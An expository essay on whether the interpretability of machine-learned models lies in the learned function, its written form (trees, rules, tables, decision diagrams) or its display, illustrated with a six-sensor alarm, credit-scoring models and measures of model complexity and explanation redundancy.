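# Is interpretability a property of a model's representation or of its display?

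## Models, representations and displays

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand a machine-learned model. Bibal's thesis *Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2020) traces interest in it back to at least the 1980s. In 1994, Yves Kodratoff published a "comprehensibility manifesto" calling on researchers to find an objective definition. People want interpretable models mostly for practical reasons. In some countries, a bank that refuses a loan has to give the applicant its reasons, and a psychologist may train a model mainly to learn about her field rather than to make predictions.

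People never see a learned model directly. Someone has to write it down in some form, such as a formula or a set of rules, and that form then has to appear on a page or a screen. A person who says she understands the model may have understood the function the computer learned, the form it was written in, or the particular display in front of her. In their survey *Interpretability of Machine Learning Models and Representations*, Bibal and Frénay (2016) observed that researchers had not clearly distinguished measuring the interpretability of models from measuring that of their representations.

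### What a learning system produces

Most of the discussion concerns supervised learning, in which the computer starts from past cases with known answers. Bibal's example is a table with a row for each patient, a column for each medical feature, such as age or blood pressure, and a column recording whether the patient had cancer. A learning algorithm looks for a function *f* that maps the features to an output close to the recorded answer. A loss function measures how close the two are, for example by squaring the difference between them. The real test of *f* is how well it does on patients whose records the algorithm did not use. A learning system is the algorithm together with its settings, and the model is the function that the system produces, regardless of how it is written down.

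Usage varies on whether "model" names a function *f* or the thing that computes it. Räz (2024), in the philosophy of science paper *ML interpretability*, reserves the word for the thing that computes *f*. He separates understanding *f* itself, which he calls functional interpretability, from understanding the inner workings of whatever computes it. If "model" instead names the function, two programs that return the same output for every possible input are the same model, even if their code has nothing in common.

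Every learning algorithm searches only a family of functions chosen by its designer, and that family usually comes with a customary notation. For example, a program that learns decision trees returns a function already written as a tree. People rarely see the function without a notation and then choose one, which is probably one reason they speak of "the tree" and "the model" as if they were the same thing.

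### Four ways of writing a model down

A *linear model* multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results: *f*(*X*) = *β* + *w*₁*X*₁ + *w*₂*X*₂ + … + *wₙXₙ*, where *β* is a constant. It can sort cases into two classes by comparing the sum with a threshold. Räz points out that a given change in an input always changes the sum by the same amount, whatever the inputs' starting values, so each weight has a plain meaning.

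A *decision tree* is a branching sequence of tests. In *Decision trees*, Molnar describes how the learning algorithm repeatedly splits the data at cut-off values of the features. Each split is an internal node, and each final subset is a leaf. A reader starts at the top, follows the branch that fits the case at each test, and finds the prediction at the leaf.

A *rule set* is a collection of if-then statements, usually with a default for cases no rule covers. In *Comprehensible Credit-Scoring Knowledge Visualization Using Decision Tables and Diagrams*, Mues, Huysmans and colleagues (2004) print one from a Benelux bank's loan data. One rule classes an applicant as bad if the applicant's savings account holds no more than 12.40 euros and the applicant works in a certain economic sector. An applicant who matches no rule is classed as good by default.

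A *decision table* sets out the same kind of knowledge in a grid. The upper rows list the conditions, the lower rows list the possible outcomes, and each column pairs one combination of condition values with its outcome. Mues and colleagues give a loan example with three conditions: whether the applicant owns property, how long she has been a client, and whether her savings are low or high. Each condition has two values, so the full table has eight columns. When a condition doesn't affect the outcome, neighbouring columns can be merged, with a dash in place of that condition's value. One merged column classes an applicant with high savings and no property as good, however long she has been a client.

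### Three layers

Bibal's thesis separates three things a person might interpret. The *model* is the mathematical mapping. The *representation* is a way of writing that mapping down, such as a tree or a set of rules. The *visualisation* is how the representation looks on the screen. "Display" is slightly broader than "visualisation" because it also includes printed text and interactive views.

He illustrates the difference between model and representation with a function of two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, that assigns every point of a plane to class A or class B. The boundary between the classes is shaped like a staircase. The function needs six cases when written as a formula and five tests when written as a tree.

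| The formula, case by case | The tree, from the top down |
|---|---|
| A if *x*₂ < 3 | *x*₂ < 3? If so, A |
| B if *x*₁ < 5 and *x*₂ > 3 | If not, *x*₁ < 5? If so, B |
| A if *x*₁ > 5 and *x*₂ < 4.8 | If not, *x*₂ < 4.8? If so, A |
| B if *x*₁ < 6.3 and *x*₂ > 4.8 | If not, *x*₁ < 6.3? If so, B |
| A if *x*₁ > 6.3 and *x*₂ < 6.8 | If not, *x*₂ < 6.8? If so, A |
| B if *x*₁ > 6.3 and *x*₂ > 6.8 | If not, B |

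The formula contains eleven comparisons and the tree contains five, because a reader following a branch already knows the results of the earlier tests and doesn't have to repeat them. The point *x*₁ = 5.5, *x*₂ = 4 fails the tree's first two tests and passes the third, so it belongs to class A. The formula gives the same answer, but the reader has to find the case that applies.

The formula and the tree are more alike than their names suggest. A reader who treats the formula's six cases as rules to try in order can drop the redundant comparisons, which leaves the tree written in words. The two are not exactly equivalent, however. The formula as Bibal prints it uses only strict inequalities, so no case covers the point *x*₁ = 4, *x*₂ = 3, which the tree puts in class B. This small slip makes the formula a different function from the tree, though only on the boundaries between cases.

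Other formulas for a tree look much shorter. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides from LMU Munich, writes any tree as a single sum, *f*(*x*) = Σ *cₘ* · 1{*x* ∈ *Rₘ*}. *Rₘ* is the region of inputs belonging to leaf *m*, and *cₘ* is the prediction at that leaf. 1{…} equals one if *x* lies in the region and zero otherwise, so the sum returns the prediction of the leaf *x* falls into. The formula is short because *Rₘ* does not specify the borders of the regions, and anyone who wants to apply the formula to the staircase has to spell out six of them.

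Whether a tree or a linear model is shorter depends on the function. For a slanted line across the same plane, the linear model is shorter. It needs only three numbers, the weights in *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and a point's class depends on whether the sum is above or below zero. A tree that tests one input at a time can follow a slanted line only in steps, and a closer fit takes more steps.

The step from representation to display is easier to overlook. Bibal prints a small tree that sorts iris flowers into three species by the width of their petals. A petal at most 0.8 cm wide means setosa, a wider one of at most 1.75 cm means versicolor, and anything wider means virginica. Each box also shows a score for how mixed the species are at that point, the number of training flowers that reached it, and their split among the species. Nobody needs those numbers to classify a new flower. A designer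 could change the display without changing the representation by removing them, colouring the boxes by species or turning the tree on its side.

Writers often fail to distinguish between models, representations and displays. To show what a complex *model* is, Bibal compares this tree with a larger one and points to the number of nodes. But nodes belong to trees, and the function has none until somebody writes it as a tree. Mues and colleagues call the decision table a "representation" in some sentences and a "visualization" in others.

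### Representations inside a neural network

Neural network researchers use "representation" in another sense. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple numerical units. During training, these layers develop patterns of activity, called *internal representations*, that stand for something in the input, such as an edge or a face in a photograph. Lipton (2018) means these when he lists "visualizations of learned representations" in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* among the ways of explaining a network after it has been trained.

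An internal representation is part of the computation that produces a network's output, and it is not designed to be read. The network's written form would be a list of its weights and the arithmetic that connects them, which for a large network is far too long to read. A researcher who works out what one pattern of activity stands for has learned something about how the network operates, but may still be unable to say how its output depends on its input overall.

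### Interpretable, comprehensible, acceptable

The literature has many words for a model that people can understand. Bibal and Frénay found that authors use "interpretability", "comprehensibility" and "understandability" as strict synonyms, and that some add "mental fit", the counterpart of a model's fit to the data. Lipton also notes papers that equate interpretability with understandability or intelligibility. He calls its strictest sense *simulatability*, which means that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation that leads to the prediction in reasonable time.

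The same papers also use terms for what happens after a person has understood a model. *Acceptability* is whether that person is willing to use it. In their one-page abstract, *Introduction to Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2016), Bibal and Frénay take an example from the computer scientist Alex Freitas. A tree with three nodes is probably easy to understand, but medical experts may reject it because they doubt that so simple a model can adequately represent a complex medical situation. *Justifiability* is agreement with what experts in the domain already know. Martens, Vanthienen and colleagues score it separately from accuracy and comprehensibility in *Performance of Classification Models from a User Perspective* (2011).

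Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, group the terms much as Bibal and Frénay do. But they treat acceptability and justifiability as further aspects of interpretability, whereas Bibal and Frénay treat them as separate concepts that depend on it. They define one model as more comprehensible than another if a user makes fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases, and as more justifiable if it violates fewer constraints from the user's prior knowledge. By these definitions, a model that predicts rising temperatures on odd-numbered days and falling temperatures on even-numbered days does very well on comprehensibility and badly on justifiability.

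This disagreement is largely about labels, since both sides hold that a person has to understand a model before she can judge it against her knowledge. But the choice of label affects what counts as evidence. If interpretability includes acceptance, a doctor's refusal of the three-node tree counts against the tree's interpretability, whereas on the narrower usage, which leaves acceptance out, it shows only that she did not want the tree. The narrower usage suits a question about what readers understand, because a new form or a more attractive drawing could make people like a model better without helping them follow it.

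Bibal uses *explainability* for something else, a model's capacity to be explained with outside tools, which matters most when nobody can read the model itself. LIME, a well-known tool of this kind, generates cases similar to the one in question, collects the opaque model's outputs for them, and trains a small readable model on the results. The person then studies this second model, which has its own form and display.

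### Three candidate answers

When someone calls a model interpretable, then, the property could belong to any of the three layers.

Interpretability could belong to the function a model computes. Some outputs depend on their inputs in a simple way and others in a complicated way, and a person who understands the dependence can carry that understanding from one notation to another. Räz treats the function as the thing to be understood, although he counts notation and pictures among the means of understanding it.

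Interpretability could be a property of the representation. People often seem to mean something like this when they say that decision trees are interpretable and neural networks are not. In *White-box Model Interpretation*, a lecture at New York University, Silva (2025) teaches linear models, trees and rule-based systems as "intrinsically interpretable" and presents visualisation as an aid to understanding them. Bibal's definition also makes the representation central, since it requires that a user with a given level of expertise understand the model through its representation within a given time.

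Interpretability could instead be a property of the display, as Bibal and Frénay suggest in a closing remark of their survey. A reader who could easily follow a clean drawing of a tree may not be able to follow the same tree when its labels overlap.

The choice affects how researchers measure interpretability. If interpretability belongs to the function or the form, they may be able to compute a number from the model, such as its node count, and have the learning algorithm keep that number low during training. If it belongs to the display, they have to test a particular display on particular people, and the result may not hold for another display.

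Bibal and Frénay describe a proposal, based on work by Claus Weihs and Ursula Sondhauss, to find out first which representation a given group of users understands best, and only then to look for the most accurate model that can be written in it. This order makes most sense if interpretability depends mainly on the representation, and less if a good display could make a low-ranked representation easy to understand.

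Suppose a loan officer cannot follow her bank's credit model. If the problem is the function itself, the bank has to train a simpler one and may lose accuracy. If the problem is the form in which the function is written, the bank can keep the model and rewrite its rules as a table. If the problem is the display, a better drawing of the same rules may be enough.

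## One classifier written in several forms

Rewriting the bank's rules as a table will help the loan officer only if a model's form affects how easily she can draw conclusions from it. Most people can multiply 73 by 27 on paper, but few could multiply LXXIII by XXVII, though the numbers are the same. *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks* (Zhang and Norman, 1994) uses this example to introduce the representational effect, in which people behave very differently when the same problem is presented in a different form. Learned classifiers show something similar even before anyone draws them, and a function with six inputs is small enough to check this by counting.

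### Informational and computational equivalence

The usual terms for such comparisons come from Larkin and Simon's *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (1987). Two representations are *informationally equivalent* if a reader can infer everything in either one from the other. They are also *computationally equivalent* if any inference that is quick and easy from one is also quick and easy from the other. Arabic and Roman numerals are informationally but not computationally equivalent. Simon had been working on the distinction since the 1970s. According to *Informational Equivalence but Computational Differences?* (2024), he hoped it would settle a dispute among psychologists about whether the mind contains image-like representations.

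Larkin and Simon used a physics problem with three pulleys, several ropes and two weights, in which the solver has to find the ratio of the weights. They wrote the problem once as a list of formal sentences and once as a structure organised by location, as a diagram is. A simulated solver applies the same four rules of statics to both versions and reaches the answer, five to one, in the same seven steps. It has to look through 138 items in the list to find the facts it needs, but in the diagram the next fact is nearly always in an adjacent place, so it hardly has to search. The figure of 138 comes from a model that scans the list item by item, and a person who made an index would have to check fewer.

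What counts as "easily" or "quickly" in these definitions depends on the reader's skills as well as on what is on the page. Larkin and Simon point out that Serbian and Croatian are nearly the same spoken language, but someone used to reading one in Cyrillic struggles to read the other in Roman letters. Physics students who have never learned to reason from diagrams get little out of drawing them. A claim that one form is easier than another is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the reader and the inference.

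### A puzzle with some of its rules built in

Zhang and Norman tested the effect on people with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player rearranges three objects of different sizes among three places. The player may move only one object at a time, may pick up only the largest object in a place, and may put an object only where it will be the largest. Eighteen undergraduates played three versions in random order. All three versions allowed the same positions and moves but differed in how many rules the player had to memorise.

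In one version the objects were oranges on plates, and players memorised all three rules. In another they were rings on poles, with the largest ring on top of each stack. Nobody could pick up a smaller ring first, so players memorised only the other two rules. In the last version they were full cups of coffee. Placing a small cup on a larger one would spill the coffee, and players couldn't move a cup with another on top of it, so they memorised only the rule about moving one object at a time. *The Interaction of Internal and External Representations in a Problem Solving Task* (Zhang, 1991) gives the averages for what appears to be the same experiment.

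| Version | Rules to memorise | Time (seconds) | Moves | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oranges on plates | 3 | 131.0 | 19.7 | 1.4 |
| Rings on poles | 2 | 83.0 | 14.0 | 0.61 |
| Cups of coffee | 1 | 53.9 | 11.4 | 0.22 |

The shortest solution takes seven moves. The oranges were clearly harder than the coffee on all three measures, but the difference between the rings and the coffee was not statistically significant. Every error broke a memorised rule rather than a built-in one.

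The experiment shows that problems with the same structure can differ a good deal in difficulty, but it doesn't isolate form as the cause. Oranges and coffee cups look and handle differently, so the versions varied in what players saw as well as in how the rules were expressed. Few players could state the built-in rules afterwards, even though they had just followed them. This matters for interpretability because a form could make a model easier to use by removing the need to understand it.

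### An alarm with six sensors

Suppose an alarm guards three doors, each with two sensors, and sounds when both sensors on any one door are on. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the sensors on the first door, *x*₃ and *x*₄ those on the second, and *x*₅ and *x*₆ those on the third, the function is

*f* = (*x*₁ and *x*₂) or (*x*₃ and *x*₄) or (*x*₅ and *x*₆).

*Decision Diagrams in Machine Learning* (Mues, Baesens and colleagues, 2004) uses this function to show how much size can vary with form, and credits the example to the computer scientist Randal Bryant.

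As a *rule set*, the function takes three rules with two conditions each, plus a default of "no alarm".

A *truth table* has a row for every combination of inputs, which makes 2⁶ = 64 rows. Each door is quiet in three of the four states of its sensors, and the alarm is silent only when all three doors are quiet. That happens in 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 rows, so the alarm sounds in the other 37.

A *decision tree* can start by testing *x*₁. If it is off, the first door cannot set off the alarm, and the reader moves on to the second. If it is on, she tests *x*₂, and either the alarm sounds or she moves on to the second door. The first door therefore takes two tests, and two branches continue to the next door, each needing its own copy of the remaining tests. The last door takes two tests, the last two doors take 2 + 2 × 2 = 6, and all three take 2 + 2 × 6 = 14. The tree has 15 leaves, of which seven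 mean "alarm" and eight mean "no alarm". No smaller tree exists, even if different branches test the sensors in different orders, because whichever sensor comes first, the tree needs at least six more tests if it is off and seven if it is on.

A *decision diagram* is like a tree whose branches can rejoin. Where the tree has two identical subtrees, the diagram has one, with two arrows leading into it. For the alarm, all the copies of the tests for later doors merge, which leaves two tests per door and six in total. Bryant, in *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* (1986), studied diagrams in which the inputs are tested in the same order along every path. He called a diagram *reduced* if it has no duplicate parts and no test whose two outcomes lead to the same place. He proved that each function has exactly one reduced diagram for a given input order.

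The order can matter a great deal. Suppose the reader tests the sensors in the order *x*₁, *x*₃, *x*₅, *x*₂, *x*₄, *x*₆, checking one sensor on every door before returning for the others. The diagram now has to distinguish every combination of results so far, so it needs one node for *x*₁, two for *x*₃ and four for *x*₅. The value of *x*₂ matters only if *x*₁ was on, so *x*₂ needs four nodes, one for each combination of *x*₃ and *x*₅. At *x*₄, the diagram needs to distinguish only whether *x*₅ was on, which takes two nodes, and *x*₆ needs one. The total is 1 + 2 + 4 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 14.

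The differences in size grow quickly with the number of doors. For *n* doors, the diagram has 2*n* tests in the good order and 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 in the bad one. With ten doors, that is 20 tests versus 2,046. The tree also has 2,046 tests, the truth table has more than a million rows, and the rule set has ten rules.

### Three questions about the alarm

A short form is not always the easiest to use. One example is the case where sensors *x*₁, *x*₄, *x*₅ and *x*₆ are on and the other two are off.

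*What is the output?* A reader who gives up on a door as soon as one sensor is off makes the same five checks with the rules, the tree or the six-test diagram. She finds *x*₁ on, *x*₂ off, *x*₃ off, *x*₅ on and *x*₆ on, so the alarm sounds. Over all 64 cases she averages about 3.5 checks, compared with about 4.2 in the 14-test diagram. The tree and the diagrams also show her which sensor to check next, whereas with the rules she has to know when to move on. In the truth table she needs all six values to find the right row, but then she can read off the output without any reasoning.

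The rule set shows directly that the alarm sounds because *x*₅ and *x*₆ are both on. The path through the tree contains five test results, three of them irrelevant. To find the reason in the truth table, the reader has to notice that the alarm sounds in all 16 rows where *x*₅ and *x*₆ are on. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, cite work by Izza and colleagues showing that tree paths often include tests that are unnecessary for the prediction. A better learning algorithm won't necessarily remove these tests. The alarm's tree is already as small as possible, and *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) cites several works observing that even optimal trees need explaining.

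*What are all the ways for the alarm to stay silent?* The rules are less helpful for this question because they cover silence only by default. The reader has to work out that each door needs at least one sensor off, and that choosing one sensor per door gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. The tree has eight "no alarm" leaves. If she follows the path to each leaf and lists only the sensors that are off, she gets the eight combinations. With the truth table, she has to condense 27 silent rows. With the diagram, she has to trace eight routes to "no alarm" one at a time because they share nodes.

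| Form | Size | Output for one case | Why it sounds | All the ways to be silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule set | 3 rules | 2 to 6 checks | Read off one rule | Work out 8 combinations |
| Truth table | 64 rows | Find one row using 6 values | Compare 16 rows | Condense 27 rows |
| Tree | 14 tests | 2 to 6 checks | Remove irrelevant tests from the path | Read off 8 leaves |
| Diagram, good order | 6 tests | 2 to 6 checks | Remove irrelevant tests from the path | Trace 8 routes |

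The best form depends on the reader as well as the question. Someone trained in logic might negate the three rules at a glance to get "every door has a sensor off", which is shorter than any list of combinations, and so prefer the rules for all three questions. The entries in the table are numbers of steps, not minutes or mistakes. Other researchers have tested tables, trees and rules on readers, or proved which questions are hard for which class of model.

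The choice of form involves similar trade-offs for computers. The alarm's rules amount to an "or of ands" formula, and Bryant notes that reversing the output of a short formula of this kind can produce an exponentially long one. With ten doors, for example, the ten rules for sounding the alarm become 1,024 combinations for silence. Reversing a diagram only requires swapping the labels on its two end points.

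Size also depends on the function. If the alarm sounded whenever an odd number of sensors were on, the rule set would need 32 rules with six conditions each, while a diagram would need only 11 tests. But Bryant proved that the diagrams for multiplying two whole numbers grow exponentially with the number of digits, whatever the order of the inputs.

### What the order of tests suggests

The forms of the alarm are informationally equivalent with respect to the function, but a tree also has an order of tests, which the function doesn't. All six sensors play the same part in the function, and a tree with *x*₆ at the top would also compute it. But the alarm's tree has *x*₁ at the top, so a reader could easily conclude that *x*₁ is the most important sensor.

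McTavish and colleagues illustrate the problem with two trees for "*x*₁ and *x*₂", one starting with *x*₁ and the other with *x*₂. The trees return the same prediction for every complete case, a relation McTavish and colleagues call predictive equivalence. But if *x*₁ is missing and *x*₂ is false, a reader of the tree that starts with *x*₁ can't get past the first test, while a reader of the other gets the answer straight away. A standard measure of importance based on a tree's splits also ranks the two inputs differently depending on the tree.

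They also checked how common this is in practice, using an algorithm that lists every tree whose score is close to the best. On COMPAS, a dataset about re-arrest after prison, it found about 12,785 trees but only 2,135 different functions. On data about who would accept a shopping coupon, there were 666 trees and 55 functions. Removing trees with obvious redundancies lowers the tree counts to 3,913 and 136. Even then, an analyst who picks one of the remaining trees is often choosing arbitrarily between forms of the same model, as well as choosing the model.

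Their remedy is to rewrite each tree as two minimal "or of ands" formulas, one for each output. Trees that make the same predictions then get the same pair of formulas. For the alarm, the pair would be the three rules for sounding and the eight combinations for silence. A reader could look up why the alarm sounds and all the ways it can stay silent, but would have eleven entries to read instead of three.

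Minimal formulas can also leave out valid reasons. Suppose a bank approves applicants who are employed with low debt, or unemployed with a guarantor. The bank will therefore approve anyone with both low debt and a guarantor, employed or not, but neither rule states this. McTavish and colleagues use a longer formula, called the Blake canonical form, when they need every such reason.

### Credit rules as trees and diagrams

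Mues and colleagues made this kind of comparison with real credit data. They trained neural networks on three sets of loan records, a public German one and two from Benelux banks (Bene1 and Bene2). They then used two programs to extract more readable models from each network. Neurorule produces if-then rules, and Trepan produces a tree whose tests can require at least *m* of *n* listed conditions.

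An extracted model can classify cases differently from the network it came from. On the German data, the network classified 77.84% of the test cases correctly, Neurorule's rules 77.25% and Trepan's tree 73.95%. The researchers then rewrote each extracted model as a tree and as a decision diagram. This changed only the form, since both versions classify every possible applicant exactly as the extracted model does.

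| Data | Extraction program | Tests in the tree | Tests in the diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | Neurorule | 14 | 7 |
| German | Trepan | 7 | 7 |
| Bene1 | Neurorule | 12 | 8 |
| Bene1 | Trepan | 29 | 14 |
| Bene2 | Neurorule | 28 | 11 |
| Bene2 | Trepan | 51 | 16 |

As with the alarm, the diagrams are smaller because they merge identical branches. The Bene1 tree for Neurorule's rules, for instance, has two such branches, both starting with a question about how long the applicant has been a client. The size of a diagram again depends on the order of the inputs, ranging from 14 to 38 tests for Trepan's Bene1 model.

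The comparison somewhat favours the diagrams, because Mues and colleagues chose the order that gave the smallest diagram and used it for the tree too. A different order might have given a smaller tree. Their paper on decision tables instead used the order that gave the smallest table, and the German credit rules then took eight tests as either a tree or a diagram. If these are the same rules that Neurorule extracted, changing the order added one test to the diagram and removed its whole advantage over the tree. Both papers also considered only trees that test the inputs in the same order on every branch. Learned trees can vary the order between branches, and some of those might be smaller.

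The table paper also applies two forms of the Bene1 rules to one applicant. He has little in savings, doesn't work in the sector named in the rules, wants to buy a second-hand car and has been a client for more than three years. A reader of the table needs four of the seven inputs to class him as good. With the rules, she has to find a condition that fails in each of the five before she can apply the default. However, the rules have an advantage that the paper doesn't mention. His purpose, years as a client and sector rule out all five rules, so she doesn't need to check his savings. With the table she does, because savings are in the top row.

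Mues and colleagues judged all the diagrams concise enough to understand easily, but they didn't test them on credit experts. They suggested that future work measure how long practitioners take to classify applicants and how many mistakes they make. Such a test could favour the trees, since a diagram with a third as many nodes may still be harder to read for someone who has never seen one.

### Why ease cannot belong to the function alone

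Ease of inference depends on how a function is written, so it isn't a property of the function itself. The rules give the reason for an alarm directly, while a reader of the tree has to separate that reason from irrelevant tests. This difficulty doesn't depend on how the tree is drawn, since the same tree typed out as nested if-statements would still have 14 tests and the same irrelevant ones on its paths.

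The function still limits what a change of form can achieve, as Bryant's result on multiplication shows. Someone who thinks interpretability is a property of the function, as Räz does, could also reply that form affects only how a reader comes to understand the alarm. That is a fair account of what she knows at the end. But Bibal's definition includes a time limit. If she could work out the model in time from its rules but not from its truth table, then by that definition it is interpretable only when written as rules.

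## Measures computed without asking a reader

The sizes of the alarm's four forms came from counting, without testing anyone. Perhaps researchers can measure interpretability in general this way, by computing a number from the written form or from the function itself. Such a *heuristic measure* is the same whoever computes it, and it doesn't depend on a designer's choice of font or the volunteers' patience. It can also guide training, as Bibal and Frénay point out. A training program may try hundreds of candidate models, which is too many to ask a loan officer about each one.

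If interpretability belongs to the function a model computes, a good measure should give the same score to every form of that function. If it belongs to the form, the easier form should get the better score. Either way, a measure is more useful if it can compare a decision tree with a neural network and takes some account of what the inputs mean.

### Counting parts

The most common measure is size, meaning the number of rules or conditions in a rule set, nodes in a tree, or non-zero weights in a linear model. Size is a property of the form, since the same alarm can be written as three rules, a tree with 14 tests or a diagram with six. It works best for comparing two models of the same type, but even then it leaves out a lot, including how many tests each case takes. A tree with 15 leaves can be arranged so that every case takes at most four tests, or so that some take 14. Michael Pazzani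 complained in 2000 that no study had shown that people find smaller models easier to understand.

Counts of different parts, such as rules and nodes, have no common unit, and some models have neither rules nor nodes. Bibal and Frénay give the example of the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that draws its boundary using a selection of stored training cases. An SVM has no nodes, so the number of nodes cannot be reduced.

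In the usual form of *minimum description length*, the best model is the one that gives the shortest message, in bits, describing both the model and the data's departures from it. The length of the model's part of the message serves as a measure of its complexity. Bibal and Frénay note that this length depends on the coding scheme for the model's parameters, which ties the measure to one type of model even though bits look like a common unit.

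The alarm shows how much the coding scheme matters. Suppose a code uses log₂ 6 bits, or about 2.6, to name one of the six sensors, one bit to mark each node of the tree as a test or a leaf, and one bit for each leaf's output. The 14-test tree then takes about 80 bits, or about 67 if the code chooses only among the sensors not yet tested on the path. The truth table takes 64 bits, one for each output in an agreed row order, so it counts as simpler than the tree under either code.

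Some researchers instead set a maximum size for models. The psychologist George Miller argued in 1956 that people can deal with only seven abstract entities at once, give or take two, so Weihs and Sondhauss proposed a maximum of seven dimensions for a model. The alarm's six sensors are within that limit, but its tree has 14 tests, and a guard who thinks in terms of doors has only three things to consider. Miller's limit also concerns what people hold in mind, whereas someone with a printed tree can look at it and needs only the current test to continue. The limit makes more sense for someone who wants to understand the whole model at once.

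### Grading types of model

Backhaus and Seiffert (2014) proposed a way to compare models that have no parts in common. As Bibal and Frénay describe it, a type of model earns one point for each of three abilities: selecting features from the input, providing data points typical of each class, and encoding information about the decision boundary in its parameters. SVMs earn one point, for encoding information about the boundary.

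The grade applies to a type of model, so a tree with ten nodes gets the same grade as a tree with ten thousand. It also gives the three abilities equal weight, so a type of model that only selects features would tie with the SVM, although a reader would learn quite different things from the two.

### Measures of the function

Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019), in *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, ignore the form altogether. Their three measures require only that someone can feed inputs to a model and record its predictions. They split the function into a sum:

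*f*(*x*) = *f*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *fₚ*(*xₚ*) + interactions.

Here *f*₀ is the average prediction, each *main effect* *fⱼ* depends on one input, and the interactions are whatever the main effects leave unexplained. To find a main effect, a program estimates, at each value of the input, how much a small change in it alters the prediction on average, then adds up these changes along the input's range.

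The *number of features used* is the number of inputs that change at least one prediction when their values are replaced, one input at a time, with values from other cases. *Interaction strength* is the share of the variation in the predictions that the main effects do not explain, so a purely additive model scores zero. *Main effect complexity* is the average number of parameters needed to approximate the main effects with straight segments. The average gives more weight to inputs that affect the prediction more, and a straight line scores one.

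The interaction strength of the alarm can be worked out by hand if all 64 cases are equally likely. Switching on a sensor makes a difference only if the other sensor on its door is on and the other two doors are quiet, which has a probability of 1/2 × 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/32. Each sensor therefore raises the probability of the alarm by 9/32 on average, and the six main effects together explain 18/37 of the variance. The interaction strength is the remaining 19/37, or about 0.51. This value is the same for the rules, the truth table, the tree and the diagram.

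The number does depend on the data. If each sensor is independently on one time in ten, the interaction strength of the same alarm rises to 0.82. When inputs vary together, one function and one dataset can also have two different decompositions. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) distinguishes a marginal decomposition, which ignores dependencies between inputs, from a conditional one, which takes them into account. If both sensors on a door nearly always switch together, the marginal version still averages over cases with one on and the other off as though they were common.

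Because these measures don't depend on a model's form, they can be used to compare very different models. On data about abalone, Molnar and colleagues found that an SVM and a random forest had the same prediction error. The SVM had simpler main effects (1.0 versus 1.7) and weaker interactions (0.12 versus 0.30), so they suggest choosing the SVM.

The same experiment included a tree at most two tests deep that used a single feature. Its main effect complexity was 3.0, well above the forest's, because the measure uses straight segments, which fit a step function poorly. Few people would find the forest easier to follow than this tree. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that their measures ignore whether a tree can represent the model, and that short trees can score badly. The tree's interaction strength was 0.02, but it should have been zero because a single feature has nothing to interact with.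 At least one of the estimates was therefore slightly off.

A function can also score badly and still be easy to describe. If the alarm sounded whenever an odd number of sensors were on, no sensor would have any effect on average and the interaction strength would be 1, yet "it sounds when an odd number of sensors are on" would describe the alarm completely. The first version of the paper, from April 2019, was called *Quantifying Interpretability of Arbitrary Machine Learning Models Through Functional Decomposition*. By September, "model complexity" had replaced "interpretability", and it is closer to what the numbers measure.

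There is still a good reason to want low scores. If a model has no interactions, one curve per input shows everything about it. With interactions, each curve is an average that may be wrong for individual cases. Molnar and colleagues trained three kinds of model on 500 simulated cases and found that the stronger a model's interactions were, the more the curves for individual cases differed from the average curve. Interaction strength therefore indicates how far any reader can trust this common kind of display.

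Molnar and colleagues also used the measures in training. The task was to predict the quality of white wines, on a scale from 0 to 10, from 11 chemical and physical properties. An automatic search ran for 500 rounds over six types of model to reduce the prediction error and the three complexity measures together. It produced 27 models with different trade-offs among these measures, of which they show four.

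| Reason for choosing it | Model | Average error | Features | Interaction strength | Main effect complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest error | Boosted trees, up to 8 deep | 0.41 | 11 | 0.64 | 4.2 |
| Lowest error with straight-line effects | SVM | 0.58 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Lowest error with weak interactions | Boosted trees, up to 3 deep | 0.52 | 11 | 0.2 | 4.5 |
| Lowest error with at most 7 features | Single tree | 0.59 | 4 | 0.2 | 2 |

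Boosted trees add up the outputs of many small trees. Using a single straight line for each property instead raises the average error from 0.41 to 0.58. A bank considering replacing its credit model with a simpler one would want to know in advance how much the error would increase.

### The length of a reason

Decision trees have a reputation for being interpretable largely because each path seems to give a short reason for its prediction. The statistician Leo Breiman wrote that on interpretability "trees rate an A+". Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020) quote him in *On Explaining Decision Trees* and then check how much of a path is needed to explain a prediction.

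A *sufficient reason* is a set of input values that guarantees the prediction whatever the other inputs are. A path through a decision tree is redundant if at least one of its conditions can be removed and the rest still guarantee the prediction. The number of unnecessary conditions on a path can grow without limit, as in a tree for a building alarm that sounds when both sensors at any one door are on. If every door except the last has its first sensor on and its second off, and the last door has both on, the path contains every sensor in the building, although the last door's two sensors are enough to guarantee the prediction. Each added door therefore adds unnecessary conditions to the path.

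The later paper *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) proves a stronger result for an alarm that sounds if any of *m* sensors is on. Every correct tree for this function has a path with *m* conditions, even though one of them is enough to determine the output. The tree has to test the sensors one after another, so when only the last one is on, the path includes all of them.

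Redundant paths are common in practice too. The 2020 study used two tree-learning programs on 80 public datasets. On average, 32.1% of the paths were redundant in trees from Interpretable AI, a commercial program, and 46.9% in trees from ITI, an older one. A well-known tree in Russell and Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook, for deciding whether to wait for a table at a restaurant, also has redundant paths. If the place is full, the tree checks whether the party is hungry before it checks the type of food, but the decision for a full Italian restaurant is the same whether or not the party is hungry. The 2022 paper found that between 55% and 75% of paths were redundant in published trees from algorithms designed to find the best small tree.

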